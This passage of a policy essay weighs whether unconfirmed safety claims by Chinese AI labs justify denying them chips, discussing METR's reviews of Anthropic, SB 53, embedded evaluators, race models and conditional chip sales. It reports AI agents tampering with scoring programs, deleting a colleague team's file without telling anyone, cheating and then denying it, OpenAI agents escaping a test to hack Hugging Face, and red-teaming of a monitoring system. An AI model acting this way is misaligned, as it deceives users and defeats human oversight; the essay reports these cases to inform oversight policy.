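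That reasoning would also apply to Chinese models. If Anthropic's models are safe mainly because they aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe on their own, weaker models from Moonshot or Z.ai should be safe too, whatever safeguards those companies use. The argument stops applying as models in either country become more capable. It also covers only misalignment, and a model too weak to cause a catastrophe on its own could still help a criminal.

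METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in the spring, when it reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". The error was small, but someone with only the published summary would probably have missed it.

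Anthropic provided more information for METR's next assessment, in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review drew on extensive non-public data, most of which readers never saw. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

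Readers of the November assessment got a better-informed verdict than in October, but they could check less of the evidence behind it. They have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement if METR is competent and independent. But METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### How often models cheat

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan began publishing the results of its own tests of released models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. The test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, a user asked an agent to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another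 team was still using and didn't report it.

Cheating rates among American models ranged from 0.8 percent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0 percent. Even models from the same company can differ widely, so we can predict very little about a model's behavior from the fact that its lab is American.

Gray Swan tested Chinese models too. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reported that open-weight models from Z.ai, Moonshot and the American company Nvidia were among those that cheated most. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 did worse still. Grok 4.7, a closed American model, cheated in 50.9 percent of runs. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. An official choosing a supplier would learn something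 useful from these results, but would do better to judge each model by its own results than by its country of origin.

A low cheating rate doesn't show that the developer follows good safety practices, for the same reasons that a high refusal rate doesn't. Gray Swan also keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, which means other testers can't repeat the work exactly. Both limitations apply regardless of the developer's country. Testers outside the United States can also detect cheating. UK AISI tested five frontier models on cyber tasks in July, and Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

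American labs' claims about released models are no easier to check than Chinese labs' claims, and closed American models are harder to test than open-weight Chinese ones. The case for premise 3 therefore has to rest on things testers can't see.

### Disclosure laws, courts and the press

California's SB 53, a frontier AI transparency law that took effect in January 2026, gives outsiders some help with those. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law protects employees who work on such risks from retaliation if they report a danger.

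The provision of SB 53 most relevant to premise 3 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A careless lab therefore risks a fine for some reassuring claims. The maximum of $1 million per violation is small for a company of this size, but a court case could do more damage, because courts can order a company to hand over documents and make its staff testify under oath. Anthropic has also filed to sell shares to the public, and American investors can sue over material misstatements in such filings.

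SB 53 has gaps. Developers can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, and they send their summaries about internal models to the state in confidence. The law requires the published framework to describe how the company manages risk, but it doesn't set a general standard for how safe a model must be, so a company could comply fully with a weak framework.

Public institutions can bring out information that a lab didn't plan to publish. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face while looking for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. According to METR's *Updates*, its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the Senate in September about this incident and wider patterns across the industry, and in October METR published the results of a separate exercise. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another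 AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses.

None of this prevented the incident, but it does show that outsiders can learn about some failures inside American labs and make them public. It doesn't show that American labs are more careful than Chinese ones, since similar incidents may have happened in China without anyone abroad hearing about them.

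Chinese regulators and testers may see as much as their American counterparts do, but less of what they see becomes public. A Chinese employee or journalist who exposed problems at a leading lab would also probably face more serious consequences than an American would. An American official relying on public evidence will therefore learn about a larger share of the problems at American labs than at Chinese ones.

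### Evaluators inside the lab

Embedded evaluators could give outsiders a more regular view of what happens inside a lab. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to admitting a team of them. The team would check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess finished models and how they are trained. Amodei called this the key step in making promises to slow AI development verifiable, and compared it to bank supervision, in which officials sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

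Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. According to 春夏冬, six METR employees got company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic encouraged its staff to speak to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment risk. It withholds customer data, legally privileged material and information about its models' architecture, though it can approve sharing relevant architectural details.

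Anthropic says it withholds the architecture because evaluators also work with other companies and might leak it by accident. The risk is real. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

Under these terms, METR can publish its analysis without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can still demand the removal of information in agreed categories, and it has the final say on what belongs in them. METR may say publicly what access it received and whether it thought a redaction was justified. If Anthropic removed the evidence behind an unwelcome finding, the public would rely mainly on METR to object.

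Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, and the consulting firm Accenture. SecureBio's pilot review of an earlier risk report gives some idea of what evaluators can do with less access. Its reviewers received an unredacted report and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. The reviewers agreed with the company's main conclusions about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review.

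Other American labs have made weaker commitments than Anthropic. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, and a headline in the Japanese press quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying his company would do the same as Anthropic. Early in the year, Google, Meta and OpenAI had joined Anthropic in a METR pilot that led to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, did not take part. By early December, no other American lab appeared to have announced evaluators with access comparable to METR's at Anthropic. Officials who treat Anthropic's arrangement as typical of American labs would overestimate how much outsiders can check.

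### Companies that choose their own overseers

Critics in the United States doubt that these arrangements provide much oversight even at Anthropic. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that METR is not, because it isn't independent enough, has too few staff and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. Gyges argued that under rules like those for accountants, conflicts of interest would probably force METR to step aside.

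Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms, and METR's right to publish without approval answers part of the objection. METR also raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August, so it probably doesn't need Anthropic's money. But the complaint about authority still applies. A bank cannot remove its supervisor for writing a critical report, because the supervisor's power comes from the law, whereas METR's access comes from an agreement with the company it is evaluating.

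Accenture's position is more awkward, because Anthropic will pay for its work directly. Anthropic itself says evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. It would prefer that a pooled fund or the government pay them, but neither arrangement exists yet. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include embedded evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Such a law could remove the problem of revocable access, depending on who chose the evaluators and who decided on redactions.

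Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, made a broader complaint about Anthropic setting its own rules. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists his objections and gives Amodei's reply. Calvin objected that the company had dropped earlier commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk, and that it had written a weaker compliance framework with nothing binding on models it uses internally. He also criticised a draft federal bill, circulated by Anthropic, that would have overridden significant parts of state law, and a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. The letter blamed the incidents on a misconfiguration and denied that they showed misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked it back.

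Amodei admitted the company could have handled the letter and the bill better, and defended the changes to its safety rules as necessary flexibility. He also listed things Anthropic had done for safety at a commercial cost, including supporting SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular. Costly actions are better evidence than statements, as Fearon's work on signalling implies. But several of Calvin's examples concern rules that Anthropic wrote for itself and later loosened, and supporting a disclosure law doesn't stop a company from loosening its own rules.

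Calvin's complaint about the draft bill matters especially for premise 3, because much of the case for trusting American labs more depends on state laws, which a lab with enough influence in Washington could help to weaken. The leak of the bill let critics object before Congress acted, which is also a point in favour of American institutions.

Yao Xu and Guo Borui offer a Chinese version of this criticism in Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). They examine a June essay in which Amodei called for compulsory testing of models above a certain size, and argue that Anthropic benefits from such warnings in three ways. A reputation for managing serious risks makes the company more attractive to investors before a share sale. Compulsory testing would cost Anthropic little, because it already does much of the work, but would burden smaller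 companies and universities. Support for chip controls and an alliance of democracies could also repair its relations with the Trump administration.

Amodei proposed banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, which would leave the United States free to use them abroad. Yao and Guo note that there would be no reason to limit a policy designed for everyone's safety to the United States. A Chinese official reading Anthropic's safety claims could reasonably ask whether the company also means the safety of people in other countries.

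Yao and Guo's commercial argument is less convincing. A requirement that applies only above a high compute threshold might never affect most universities or small companies, so the burden depends on where legislators set the threshold. A commercial motive also doesn't make a safety claim false, and Yao and Guo write that safety and commercial interests can reinforce each other. The testing Amodei proposed would make Anthropic's claims easier for outsiders to check, even if he proposed it partly to hurt competitors. Still, the Fudan analysis gives a good reason not to take on trust what Anthropic writes about itself or about Chinese labs.

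### What a foreign government can rely on

Most of these protections are much weaker for someone in Beijing. A Chinese official can read METR's reviews and the reports that SB 53 requires, but can't see the confidential summaries that go to California, question a whistleblower under oath or inspect what Anthropic redacted. The redactions are partly meant to keep information from other developers, which would include Chinese ones. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cited Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatable tests matter most to a suspicious foreigner, who can rerun a test but has to take METR's word for what it saw inside Anthropic's offices.

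Even testing can depend on the American government. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Fudan University, the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and the company had to disable the models for everyone because it couldn't separate foreign users from the rest. Washington may have had good safety reasons, but a Chinese official would notice that the American government can tell an American lab what to do at short notice, which is much of what Americans fear about Chinese labs and their government.

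A foreigner can still learn something from reports that damage the company they describe. Anthropic had little to gain by disclosing in August that agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring, or by letting METR publish its doubts about the company's safeguards. An official in Beijing who thinks METR is too friendly to Anthropic has more reason to believe METR's criticism, but little reason to accept its conclusion that the risk was low.

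The difference between the countries is mostly one of degree, and it lies in the institutions around the labs. Inspectors would need the same kinds of records to check how Moonshot trained a model as to check how Anthropic did. Moonshot could give six outside evaluators desks and laptops tomorrow, and Tencent has already published third-party tests. The countries come closest to differing in kind when evaluators find something that both the lab and its government want to keep quiet. Courts and a free press would help protect METR, while an evaluator in Shanghai would have much less protection. Even METR, though, might not get access to a secret American military project.

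This gives an American official a legitimate reason to think that carelessness at an American lab is more likely to come to light, but it is weaker evidence that the lab is careful.

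## Whether denying compute is the right response to an unconfirmed claim

Suppose an official in Washington has good reason to rate a Chinese lab as dangerous because it has published nothing where a careful lab normally would. Using the invented numbers from earlier, the official puts the chance that the lab causes a catastrophe over the next year at 4.5 percent. Premise 4 implies that the official should therefore refuse to sell it chips, but the official also needs to know how much of that risk would go away if the lab had fewer chips, and whether refusing would create new risks.

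Under those numbers, a careful lab carries a 1 percent risk and a careless one 5 percent. Suppose having fewer chips would weaken the lab's models and reduce both risks by the same proportion, but the lab would respond by dropping all its precautions. It would then certainly be careless, so denial would have to cut the danger from its models by more than 10 percent to bring the risk below the official's current estimate of 4.5 percent. For a lab the official knows nothing about and rates at 3 percent, the cut would have to exceed 40 percent.

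The case for denying a lab compute is strongest when other evidence suggests the lab is careless, and much weaker when its only known fault is that nobody can check its safety claims.

### What denial achieves without trust

An official can refuse an export licence without trusting the lab's safety claims. They need to know who the buyer is and where the chips will end up, which smuggling makes hard, but they don't need training records or staff interviews. Most ways of verifying a lab's safety work require its cooperation, and the technical methods weren't ready to deploy in 2026.

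Denial could also limit what a careless lab can build. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) assume that a model's performance rises with some power of the compute behind it. They often use a power of one half as an illustration, which means a lab with a quarter of the compute gets half the performance. The real relationship depends on how performance is measured, and the limit loosens as researchers learn to train equally good models with fewer chips. American controls on advanced AI chips date from October 2022, yet CAISI thought Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was about as capable as a model OpenAI had released six months earlier. Chinese labs might have been even closer to the frontier without the controls, but the controls evidently haven't kept them far from it.

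A delay would also give researchers time to develop better safety tests and ways to verify them. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, so taking resources away delays it. Whether the delay makes AGI safer depends on the number of competing firms, because more resources raise the risk on one side of a critical number and lower it on the other. Above that number, firms race even though they expect to lose by reaching AGI. This result concerns resources across a whole industry, so it applies only loosely to a policy that restricts one country's labs.

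Anthropic also argues that a large American lead would make it easier to engage Chinese experts on safety. A lead might let the leader be more careful, too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The probability that this AI works safely equals the team's safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

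*Enmity* is how much the teams mind losing, on a scale from 0, where they don't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If all the teams know each other's capability, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity of 0.8, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of only 25 percent, while a lead of 0.8 lets the leader take every precaution. The leader can be this careful because the runner-up would have to take more risk than the prize is worth to overtake it.

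The formal argument for wanting a wide lead is respectable, but it assumes that the leader uses the lead to work on safety. A real company might use it to win customers. The model also contains no negotiations, so we can't use it to judge whether Chinese experts would talk more openly to a country that was far ahead.

The size of the advantage matters too. Jensen and colleagues find that giving one competitor cheaper compute can at first make a disaster more likely, and that only a very large subsidy drives the risk towards zero. They also find that subsidising a developer that is *much* more safety-conscious than its competitors usually helps, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more so often does harm. By safety-conscious they mean believing that safety is expensive to achieve. Some American labs may be much more careful than some Chinese ones, but test results vary so widely within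 each country that it seems safer to describe American labs as a group as only somewhat more careful. The comparison with export controls is imperfect because they widen the gap by reducing the rival's compute, not by increasing the leader's.

### A comparison with preventive war

Governments have faced a similar decision about suspected weapons programmes: act now on poor evidence, or wait and perhaps find out too late. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, analyse the military version. Their argument runs as follows:

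1. A state could shift the balance of power in its favour by investing in a new weapon.
2. If its rival can see the investment, the rival can threaten to attack before the weapon is ready. The state expects this and doesn't invest, so there is no war.
3. If the rival can't see the investment, the state may be tempted to build the weapon secretly and present it as a fait accompli.
4. The rival knows about this temptation, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

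Some of those attacks will hit states that were building nothing. Suppose a successful secret programme would do the rival 100 units of harm and a preventive war would do it 40. War then looks worthwhile once the chance that the programme exists passes 40 percent. If war did only 10 units of harm, the threshold would fall to 10 percent, and a government that attacked just above it would be wrong almost nine times in ten. Debs and Monteiro similarly find that more effective preventive wars are more likely to hit states that aren't arming. Their main illustration is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

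A government loses far less by refusing to sell chips than by going to war, so it will refuse on thinner evidence and wrongly deny chips to more labs that are careful. These mistakes also do less damage, because refusing an export licence kills nobody and the government can reverse the decision the next year.

The comparison with preventive war fails in a more important way. A state can avoid such a war by visibly not arming, but a Chinese lab can't escape a control based on nationality by testing its models more thoroughly. The control therefore gives the lab no reason to be careful, while a threat that depended on its conduct might.

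The hidden fact also differs from the weapons case, because Moonshot announces its models and outsiders can't see only how carefully it built them. A secret weapon benefits the state that builds it, whereas an AI accident in Beijing would probably hurt Chinese people first, so the Chinese government has its own reasons to restrain a careless lab. Those reasons don't reduce the risk of misuse, and the comparison with weapons is much closer if the official fears that the Chinese state will use a capable model against the United States.

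### How denial looks from Beijing

In 1978, the political scientist Robert Jervis wrote the classic account of the *security dilemma*, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. The others respond in kind, and everyone may end up worse off even if nobody wanted a conflict. Jervis thought the dilemma was worst when attacking was easier than defending and states couldn't tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

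Chip controls fit the second condition well. Washington would block the same chips whether it feared an accident in a Chinese lab or wanted American companies to dominate the industry. Those chips can also train medical or military models, so Beijing can reasonably see a control as an attack on its economy and its defences, whatever the motive.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* both called for the AI industry to slow down and urged Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking tools from China, stop smugglers and close off Chinese use of data centres abroad. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry said the essay showed the United States seeking "technological hegemony". The ministry treated a company executive's personal essay as evidence of what the American government wanted.

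The *Global Times* then cited three researchers to develop the point. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, objected that Amodei wanted both China's cooperation and a wider American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

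The security dilemma would lead us to expect this reaction from Beijing, but the reaction isn't very strong evidence. Chinese officials would condemn chip controls whatever they privately believed about Amodei's motives, and a state-run newspaper chose the researchers. The episode does show how easily a safety argument loses credibility abroad when it comes with a request to restrict a competitor, but not that any Chinese lab became less careful as a result.

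The quarrel did not stop diplomacy either. The same month, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents and to hold talks on AI, and in November MacCarthy still thought the safety dialogue was on track. The United States was still licensing some advanced chips for China at the time, so we know that talks can continue under partial denial. We don't know whether they would continue under a complete cutoff.

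The hotline wouldn't verify anything, because a message from Beijing about an accident would still be an unverified claim. An embarrassing admission is easier to believe than a reassurance, though.

Denial may also make verification harder later by giving labs a reason to hide their hardware. A lab that buys restricted chips through a third country can't list them in an inventory without exposing its supplier. A lab that switches to Chinese-made chips no longer appears in American companies' sales records. Both would undermine compute accounting, which can rule out a secret run only on chips that inspectors know about. In the earlier example, where a prohibited run needed 10 million chip-hours, 20,000 undeclared chips of the same type would supply 14.4 million in 30 days.

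Defenders of denying compute can reply that China wants its own chip industry anyway, and that restricting chipmaking equipment slows that industry down. That seems right, so American sales wouldn't necessarily keep Chinese labs using chips that outsiders can count. The reply is weaker on smuggled chips, which labs have reason to hide only because the controls exist.

### What race models say about information

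Armstrong and colleagues found that, in several cases, rivals are less safe when they know more about each other. They compared races in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own, with races in which each team knows only its own and races in which everyone knows everything. The table shows results from their formulas for two teams. The "capability range" is the highest capability a team might have. When it is large, skill matters more and cutting corners helps less.

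| Enmity | Capability range | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest here because a team that doesn't know whether it is weak or strong can't tell when a gamble is worth taking. Once teams know their own capability, learning about the others lowers the risk in the bottom row, where enmity is lower, but raises it in the middle row. Halving enmity while keeping the capability range at 1 lowers the risk in every column, which is a reason to worry about any policy that makes two governments more hostile.

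In this model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. What they call *decisiveness* determines how strongly a lead in performance affects the chance of winning. Even a weak competitor has a fair chance when decisiveness is low, but the smallest lead settles the race when it is very high.

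When capabilities are public knowledge, rivals may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut corners to get ahead. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until decisiveness reaches about 6, the level at which a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning. Above that level, the temptation to cut corners in a close race outweighs the benefit of discovering a wide gap.

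The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of private information. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States quickly built up its own arsenal. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. American officials had assumed the worst about a rival they couldn't inspect, and their response helped drive an arms race.

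But the Americans were wrong about Soviet *capability*, and both models are also about knowledge of capability, while the unconfirmed claims in premise 1 are about safety. In the models, every team follows the same known reasoning, so each can work out how careful its rivals will be, at least on average, and never has to wonder whether a rival is lying about its precautions. Armstrong and colleagues mention uncertainty about safety levels only in a footnote, as something a later model could add.

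Their warning about too much information is therefore no reason to leave safety claims unconfirmed, and the more favourable result from Emery-Xu and colleagues doesn't prove that safety inspections would help. The warning does seem to apply to a side effect of inspections, because an inspector who checks how carefully a lab works will usually learn how capable its models are. In a close and decisive race, that knowledge could make both sides less careful. A cryptographic proof that showed only that a model had passed a safety test would avoid much of this problem.

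### Whether falling behind makes labs less careful

If denial works, Chinese labs will be further behind, and they may neglect safety to catch up. The formal models give mixed support for this worry. For a very decisive race in which both sides know each other's capabilities and enmity is 0.8, Emery-Xu and colleagues' formulas give the leader a safety level of 50 percent and the trailing side 10 percent when the gap between them is 0.4. If the gap widens to 0.8, those figures rise to 100 and 20 percent. The trailing side is always much less careful than the leader, but a wider gap makes it more careful because it has less hope of winning.

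That would be reassuring if the winner were the only one who could cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let both sides' choices affect the outcome, they found that the race became more dangerous as the loser's safety mattered more. AI seems closer to this version, because a lab doesn't need the world's best model to cause a serious accident.

Hostility also affects the risk. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a trailing state that is only moderately adversarial, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite related work from 2021 in which a wider gap between rivals raises risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. So denial might make a race safer by widening the gap or more dangerous by making the rivals more hostile, and we can't tell from the models which effect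 would be larger in practice.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, describe a situation that should worry a cautious American government. Each of two countries chooses either to pause work on superintelligent AI or to race on with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. In one of the four outcomes they identify, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway. The trailing country keeps racing because it sees a small chance to overtake and doesn't think a catastrophe would be bad enough to justify stopping. If both countries thought it would be bad enough, both would pause. Chip controls change the gap between the countries but don't persuade the trailing one of the danger. They might make it less convinced, if Beijing comes to treat safety warnings as excuses for containment.

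Losing compute would also leave a lab with less to spend on safety. Jensen and colleagues show that when identical labs all pay more for compute, safety improves only if it gets harder to achieve fast enough as performance rises. Suppose a lab loses half its compute and cuts its spending on performance and safety equally. If safety is much harder for more capable models, the resulting weaker model is easier to control, and in one version of their equations the lab's odds of avoiding a disaster improve by about 19 percent. If safety gets only slightly harder, the lost safety work matters more and the odds worsen by about 16 percent. Nobody has measured which case better describes frontier models.

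*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) also provides some direct evidence about how people behave in races. It analyses the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, a player could choose Safe and move one step, or choose Unsafe, move one and a half steps and earn more money. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. The player in front at the end won a prize worth £2.

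Each Unsafe choice also added to the risk of a setback that could wipe out a winner's earnings. For a player who always chose Unsafe, this risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Players could see each other's choices, progress and accumulated risk.

Neither of the researchers' two preregistered main predictions held up. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time in both groups (a standardised difference of 0.03). Players' appetite for risk in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices either. In the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The standardised differences from the other two groups were small to moderate, at 0.34 and 0.32.

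The finding in the title came from analyses the researchers chose after seeing these results, and it is fragile. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The same estimates suggest the reverse for players who had just chosen Unsafe, with those in front slightly more likely to choose it again. In a simpler analysis that averaged over these situations, being behind didn't make players more likely to choose Unsafe.

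Players' reactions to each other were clearer. Players who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next if their opponent had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. That would raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent. This result was also exploratory. It fell just short of significance in the type of analysis the researchers had originally registered, but held up across the versions in their main table.

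These results don't carry over easily to governments. The players were strangers competing for a couple of pounds, and a setback hurt only the player who had won, whereas a real AI catastrophe would hurt bystanders too. Every pair also played by the same competitive rules, and nobody fell behind because an opponent had withheld something from them, so the experiment didn't test anything like a chip control. It is weak evidence that denying compute would push Chinese labs to cut corners.

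It is slightly better evidence that people copy a rival's carelessness. But the players could see what their opponents had done, while an official judging Moonshot cannot see what the lab has done. If people react the same way to carelessness they only suspect, unconfirmed safety claims could make both countries less careful even if neither lab had been careless at first.

### Selling chips on conditions

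A government could supply compute on terms that let it learn something or keep some control, instead of refusing all sales or selling freely.

| Policy | What the supplier can confirm | What the lab gives up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Who the buyer is | Access to the supplier's chips | Careful and careless labs get the same treatment |
| Chips with location checks | Roughly where the chips are | Freedom to move or resell them | Location reveals nothing about use |
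| Cloud access with monitoring | Who the customer is and how much compute it uses | Independence and some privacy | The lab may not trust the provider |
| Chips in exchange for inspection | Much of how the lab trains and tests its models | Access to valuable secrets | The supplier can't take back delivered chips |

Senator Cotton's Chip Security Act, which deals with location checks on chips, was still before Congress in September 2026, according to Roll Call. One way to check a chip's location is to have a trusted server send it a coded message and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. An exporter that sold chips to a data centre in Malaysia could use this check to find out if somebody moved them to Shenzhen.

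This would mainly make denial easier to enforce. It could also allow some sales to third countries that officials would otherwise block for fear of smuggling. It wouldn't help anyone confirm a safety claim, because a careless lab and a careful one can use chips in the same place.

With cloud access, the chips stay in the provider's data centre and the lab rents time on them. The provider knows how much compute each customer uses, and could pause any training run above an agreed size until the lab had completed specified safety tests. It could also end the service if the lab broke the terms, whereas a seller has little power over chips it has already shipped. But a Chinese lab with any alternative might reasonably decline, because it would have to put its data and weights on machines that a rival state's companies control. It might also fear losing access, since Washington ordered Anthropic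 in June 2026 to suspend foreigners' access to two models.

Offering chips in exchange for inspection would do the most to answer the original complaint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a similar bargain, in which a trailing country agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can be self-enforcing if both countries do better by keeping to it. But when technological leadership is very valuable, the pact works only if the gap between the countries is neither too small nor too large. Emery-Xu and colleagues see something like this in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries accept openness about their nuclear work and get help with peaceful technology.

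A supplier could limit its losses by delivering chips in instalments. If it sold 10,000 chips after each successful quarterly inspection, a lab that cheated would keep the chips it already had but lose all future deliveries. That penalty matters as long as the lab expects to need more chips and can't get them elsewhere, so a supplier that has already pushed the lab towards Chinese chips has less leverage.

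Attaching conditions to chip licences would make a lab's behaviour more informative about how careful it is. Under a ban based on nationality, a Chinese lab can't obtain chips by publishing better evidence of safety, so it has less reason to disclose that evidence. If a licence depends on inspection, a careful lab has more to gain by agreeing than a careless one. Refusal would then be modest evidence of carelessness, since a careful lab may also refuse in order to protect its secrets.

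An unconfirmed safety claim is a better reason to attach conditions to chip sales than to ban them. But a condition is only as good as the means of checking it, and no Chinese or American lab yet has inspectors from the rival state working inside it. Until one does, an official who wants to know how a lab trains its models has to refuse the chips, sell them without knowing, or offer monitored cloud access and see whether the lab accepts. The cloud offer seems the most useful for reducing accident risk, because the provider can withdraw access and the lab's answer shows whether it will accept monitoring. An official who mainly fears the Chinese state will still prefer denial, whether or not anyone can confirm the lab's safety work.

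## What drives support for denying compute to China

An official who would deny chips to a Chinese lab even after inspectors had confirmed its safety claims is a counterexample to claim 5, because the lack of confirmation can't be that official's motive. For claim 5 to hold, most supporters would have to change their minds if they learned that the lab was careful.

### If inspectors confirmed that a lab was careful

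Suppose a Chinese lab let American inspectors spend a year reading its training records, questioning its staff and trying to get round its safeguards, and they reported that it was as careful as the best American lab. Its models would be as capable as before, and it would still answer to the Chinese government. People who had wanted to deny it chips might still want to, depending on their reasons.

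| Main reason for denying compute | After the inspectors' report | Attitude to an equally opaque lab in an allied country |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can check the lab's claims | Support falls | Deny it chips too |
| The lab is probably careless | Support falls | Deny it chips only if there are signs of carelessness |
| The Chinese military could use its models | Support holds or rises | Sell to it |
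| The Chinese state could use its models for repression | Support holds or rises | Sell to it, unless the ally is repressive |
| It competes with American companies | Support holds or rises | Depends how strong a competitor it is |

Support for denying compute could rise in the last three cases because a controllable model is more useful to an army and easier to sell to a foreign bank than an erratic one.

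The first two reasons predict the same fall in support, so this test can't distinguish worry about missing confirmation from a belief that the lab is careless, but a variation could. Suppose inspectors visit ten Chinese labs, find five careful and five careless, and refuse to say which is which. With the invented numbers used earlier, the risk from any one of them is 3 percent. An official who thinks an unvisited lab is equally likely to be careful or careless also puts its risk at 3 percent. If the official is keener to deny chips to the unvisited lab than to one of the ten, the lack of confirmation itself is affecting support, as with Ellsberg's urns.

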